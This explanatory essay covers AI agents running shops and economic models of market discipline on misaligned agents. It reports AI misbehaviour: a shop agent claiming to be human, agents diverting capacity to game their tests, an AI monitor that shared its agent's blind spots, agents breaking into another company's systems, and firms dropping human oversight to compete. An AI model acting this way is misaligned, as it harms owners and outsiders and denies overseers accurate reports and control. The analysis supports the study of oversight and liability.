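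In Project Vend, Anthropic had a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but people still had to deliver goods, stock the shelves and get the agents out of awkward deals. In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the AI "chief executive" above it were ready to agree when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such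 contracts.

Andon Labs, the start-up that helped run Project Vend, has since put AI agents in charge of whole shops. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle buying, logistics and messages to customers, and people do the physical work. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna received $100,000 and a lease costing $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but scheduled no one for opening day. The founders helped with the lease and permits, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

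By September, Luna had $60,000 left, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist.

An AI-run café in Stockholm has done no better. It opened in April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it spent over $16,000 and took in $5,700 in roughly its first month. Its AI manager, Mona, had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café still had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the AI model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

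Customers have disciplined these shops by buying little from them. The shops stay open because Andon Labs wants to learn where AI managers fail, and its founders did not expect the San Francisco shop to be lucrative. An owner who has reasons besides profit to keep a firm open can therefore protect it from market pressure for a while. Neither shop has shares that investors can trade, so the trials cannot show how a share price would affect an AI manager. In September, Andon Labs announced a trial version of Pion, software intended to run any company autonomously. It may lead to more businesses run by AI.

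### How wages and prices could restrain an AI agent

With little evidence available, Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, uses a model to ask whether market prices could restrain an AI agent that misuses its firm's computing capacity. The agent puts an amount b of the firm's capacity A into an unauthorised task and the rest, A − b, into useful work. For example, a coding agent might spend computing time on passing its tests without producing the software the firm needs. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

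The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit from useful work, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which the owner does not value. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. X is the total capacity that agents divert across the economy. A higher X raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. m(X) is the expected share of profits that people keep. If a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and would destroy half of all income, m is 0.95.

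The agent diverts capacity until the next unit would add no more to its score than it would take from expected profit. If agents everywhere begin to divert more, workers have less useful computing to work with and produce less, so firms want fewer of them. The same number of people still want work, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a stronger reason not to divert it.

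In Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity lowers output and wages by 13 per cent. The profit from another unit of useful capacity rises by 74 per cent, but it would rise by 59 per cent even if wages stayed the same, because useful capacity has become scarcer within each firm. Lower wages therefore add fairly little to the restraint, and they do so at workers' expense.

Product prices can also restrain agents. In an example with two industries, more AI capacity in consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and expensive. The higher price makes useful work in software more profitable, so software agents divert less. The effect disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

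This kind of discipline works only on an agent that values profit to some extent. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. The discipline also does not depend on share prices, since no shares trade in the model and investors learn nothing. Limits to arbitrage therefore do not weaken it, but the model gives no reason to think that investors could restrain an AI-run firm.

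### Why diversion can encourage more diversion

The risk of a disaster weakens this restraint because a disaster destroys profits but leaves the agent's score unchanged. When other agents divert a lot, each agent expects less profit to survive, so its score becomes more attractive by comparison. If a disaster reduced profits and scores in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

If the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter gives an example in which a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of income. Three levels of diversion are then consistent with themselves, meaning that if agents expect that level, they will choose it. The other figures below follow from the example's parameters, with output set at 100 when nobody diverts anything:

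| Capacity diverted | Output before any disaster | Chance of disaster | Output people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 14% | 86 |
| 35% | 92 | 83% | 16 |
| 87% | 66 | 99% | 1.5 |

The middle level, 35 per cent, is a tipping point. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, they will divert more than they expected, and if they raise their expectations to match, diversion climbs towards 87 per cent. If they expect slightly less, it falls towards 3 per cent. This assumes that agents always expect the level of diversion that their previous expectations led to. Pinter does not model how a real economy would move from one level to another.

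Owners do not fully correct the problem because each firm has a negligible effect on the total risk. In the one-industry version, they install too much AI capacity. A small cut by all firms together, or a shift of some spending from capacity to checking the agents' work, would leave people better off. In one example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other.

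Many firms may also depend on a single AI provider. If one system directed the agents at many firms, it would take into account that diversion lowers those firms' wage bills, which makes diversion cheaper, but also that diversion puts all their profits at risk. Pinter finds that concentrating control like this could either increase or reduce diversion.

### Estimates from language models

To get a rough idea of realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model gave three sets of estimates of how strongly agents would be tempted to divert capacity, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would survive a disaster. The central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1.01 and 6.63 per cent of capacity, that the chance of a disaster would be between 0.10 and 1.33 per cent, and that there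 would be only one equilibrium.

These results are not evidence that real agents divert little. As Pinter points out, low diversion is largely an input to the exercise, because it was among the language models' assumptions before he added the risk of disaster. That risk raised diversion by at most 0.126 percentage points. In two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied, the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 per cent. Estimating the model from data on agents' actual behaviour, as Pinter suggests, would be much more informative.

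### When competition rewards less oversight

Market pressure may weaken human oversight of firms. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI systems make better and faster decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose to firms that do not. They also argue that investors will prefer AI-driven firms because software is easier to copy and expand than a human workforce.

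Suppose two firms each earn $50 million a year before the cost of oversight. One spends $10 million on people who review its AI system's decisions, and the other spends nothing. If investors pay 20 times earnings, the first firm is worth $800 million and the second $1 billion. The second can raise money more cheaply and charge lower prices. More accurate share prices would reward the second firm more reliably, so they would not remove its advantage.

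The result changes if the reviewers prevent mistakes that would cost the firm more than $10 million a year. Human supervision probably still pays for itself in a shop like Claudius's. The argument therefore depends on AI systems becoming good enough that review costs a firm more than it saves. It applies sooner if outsiders bear most of the harm from mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure how strongly investors reward firms for giving up control.

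Pinter's concern also differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues. If an agent pursued only profit, f(b) would be zero and it would divert nothing, so Pinter's model would have no misalignment to correct. Kulveit and colleagues would still be concerned. They think markets serve people largely because firms need human workers and customers, so if firms needed them less, an agent could serve its owner perfectly and still do little for anyone else.

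In one of Pinter's extensions, the agents behave better by the owners' standard, but workers end up worse off. AI takes over more tasks, and labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 per cent while computing capacity stays the same. Useful work becomes more rewarding, so diversion drops from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity and output rises by about 5 per cent. Wages fall by about 11 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still prosper through share ownership or government payments, but expect them to have less influence over what the economy produces.

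### Investors who cannot judge the strategy

Shleifer and Vishny assumed that investors who cannot judge a fund's strategy will judge the fund by its past returns. It seems reasonable to extend this assumption to shareholders in an AI-run firm whose decisions nobody fully understands, though Shleifer and Vishny were not writing about AI.

If so, investors would reward hidden risks for as long as they paid off. Suppose an AI-run firm adopts a strategy that earns an extra 3 percentage points a year but has a 2 per cent chance each year of ruining the firm. After five years, about 90 per cent of firms using it would have excellent records, and investors would probably give them more money. Investors might also abandon a sound firm after a run of bad luck.

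Some measures of performance could make this worse. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, the Stockholm café's AI manager stopped buying pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste. After that, customers who wanted lunch left. An investor who saw only the waste figures would have thought the café was improving. In Pinter's terms, this was probably a mistake in useful work, not diversion, but an outsider might struggle to tell the two apart.

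### Logs and AI analysts

AI-run firms might be easier to monitor than ordinary ones. Human managers make many decisions in private conversations, whereas an AI agent can leave a record of every message, order and payment. AI analysts could read far more of these records than people. The founders of Andon Labs say they want to be the first to run such businesses "while monitoring every interaction".

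Investors would need access to the records themselves. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the voice of the San Francisco shop's AI manager, responds to a request for logs that separate human decisions from AI ones. It claims that the manager makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers harder problems to "the Board". The newspaper reporter who visited the shop wrote that people had to approve every decision. Detailed logs could settle this disagreement, but a firm with competitors would have good reason to keep them private.

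AI monitors may also miss the same things as the AI systems they monitor. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds, which cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A monitor built on a different model might do better, though the agents' failure to notice the onion law suggests that it should also have specific legal checks.

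More information does not help if investors cannot use it or do not believe it. Busy human analysts became less accurate when an AI tool gave them more sources, and Wirecard's shares rose for years after short sellers published accusations of fraud. Employees have exposed more corporate frauds than the US Securities and Exchange Commission has, and AI-run firms would have fewer employees. The AI systems' logs could make up for this only if someone outside the firm had the right to read them and a reason to do so.

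### Measuring how investors react to AI break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pinter cites the attack as an example of one firm's agents imposing costs on another. If investors discipline such behaviour, an attack like this should lower the share price of the firm whose agents carried it out.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, so researchers would have to study listed companies with a stake in it. The effect on those companies' share prices could be too small to detect. If OpenAI accounts for 5 per cent of a listed company's value and the attack leads investors to value OpenAI 10 per cent lower, the listed company's shares should fall by 0.5 per cent, less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

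Even a clear fall in the share price would be hard to interpret. Investors might expect lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, or they might be selling all AI shares, as some did in September. A small fall or a rise would not show that investors thought the attack was harmless, because outsiders might bear much of the harm.

### Making owners and insurers pay

Legal liability can turn harm to outsiders into a cost that investors care about. In an essay summarised in ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?*, John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller consider how this could work for companies without human directors. They expect AI to take over limited subsidiaries first. For fully AI-run companies, they suggest that regulators might assess the controlling algorithms in advance. The companies would also face strict liability, paying for harm even if nobody was negligent, and would have to insure against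 it.

Insurance matters because shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. Suppose an AI-run firm worth $1 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $1 million. A safety measure that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save them $500,000 a year, so they would oppose it. If the firm had to insure against the full amount at a fair price, the same measure would cut its premium by $25 million a year and raise its profits. Investors would then have a reason to support the measure even if they knew nothing about AI.

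The insurer then has to judge the risk that investors could not. It might insist on seeing the firm's logs, which investors seldom see, but it would have few past AI accidents from which to estimate the risk. Before 2008, sellers of insurance on mortgage securities charged far too little, even though they had data on every loan. Few insurers could pay a $50 billion claim, so a law requiring insurance would probably have to set the minimum coverage below the worst possible harm.

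Armour and Eidenmüller's alternative is to make shareholders pay for whatever harm the company cannot cover, in proportion to their holdings. In the example, an investor with 1 per cent of the firm would hold $10 million of shares and could owe another $490 million. She would have a strong reason to investigate the firm before buying, but also to sell her shares to someone who could not pay, so courts might struggle to collect.

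Both proposals require a court to know which company was responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI agents can copy themselves, work in changing groups and then disappear. It proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp would hold its own money and computing capacity, sign contracts, and pay damages if it lost a lawsuit. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the company and its human owners.

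Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would respond to the threat of lawsuits even if their AI managers did not care about the law. The managers would need money and computing capacity to achieve any goal, and paying damages would leave them with less of both. They would therefore take precautions and choose carefully which other agents could act for the company. Companies with careless managers would run out of resources and close.

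This reasoning is sensible for harms that courts can detect and that the company can pay for. But competition would not remove an A-corp that hid the harm it caused, and an A-corp with few assets would have little to lose, so it might still need compulsory insurance. A-corps would also put more property under AI control, which could speed up the loss of human influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

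Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough firms to adopt the structure voluntarily, so they think the law would have to require it. Armour and Eidenmüller warn that competition between governments makes such strict rules harder to impose. A country that required full insurance could lose AI-run companies to one that did not, even if those companies kept selling to the same customers.
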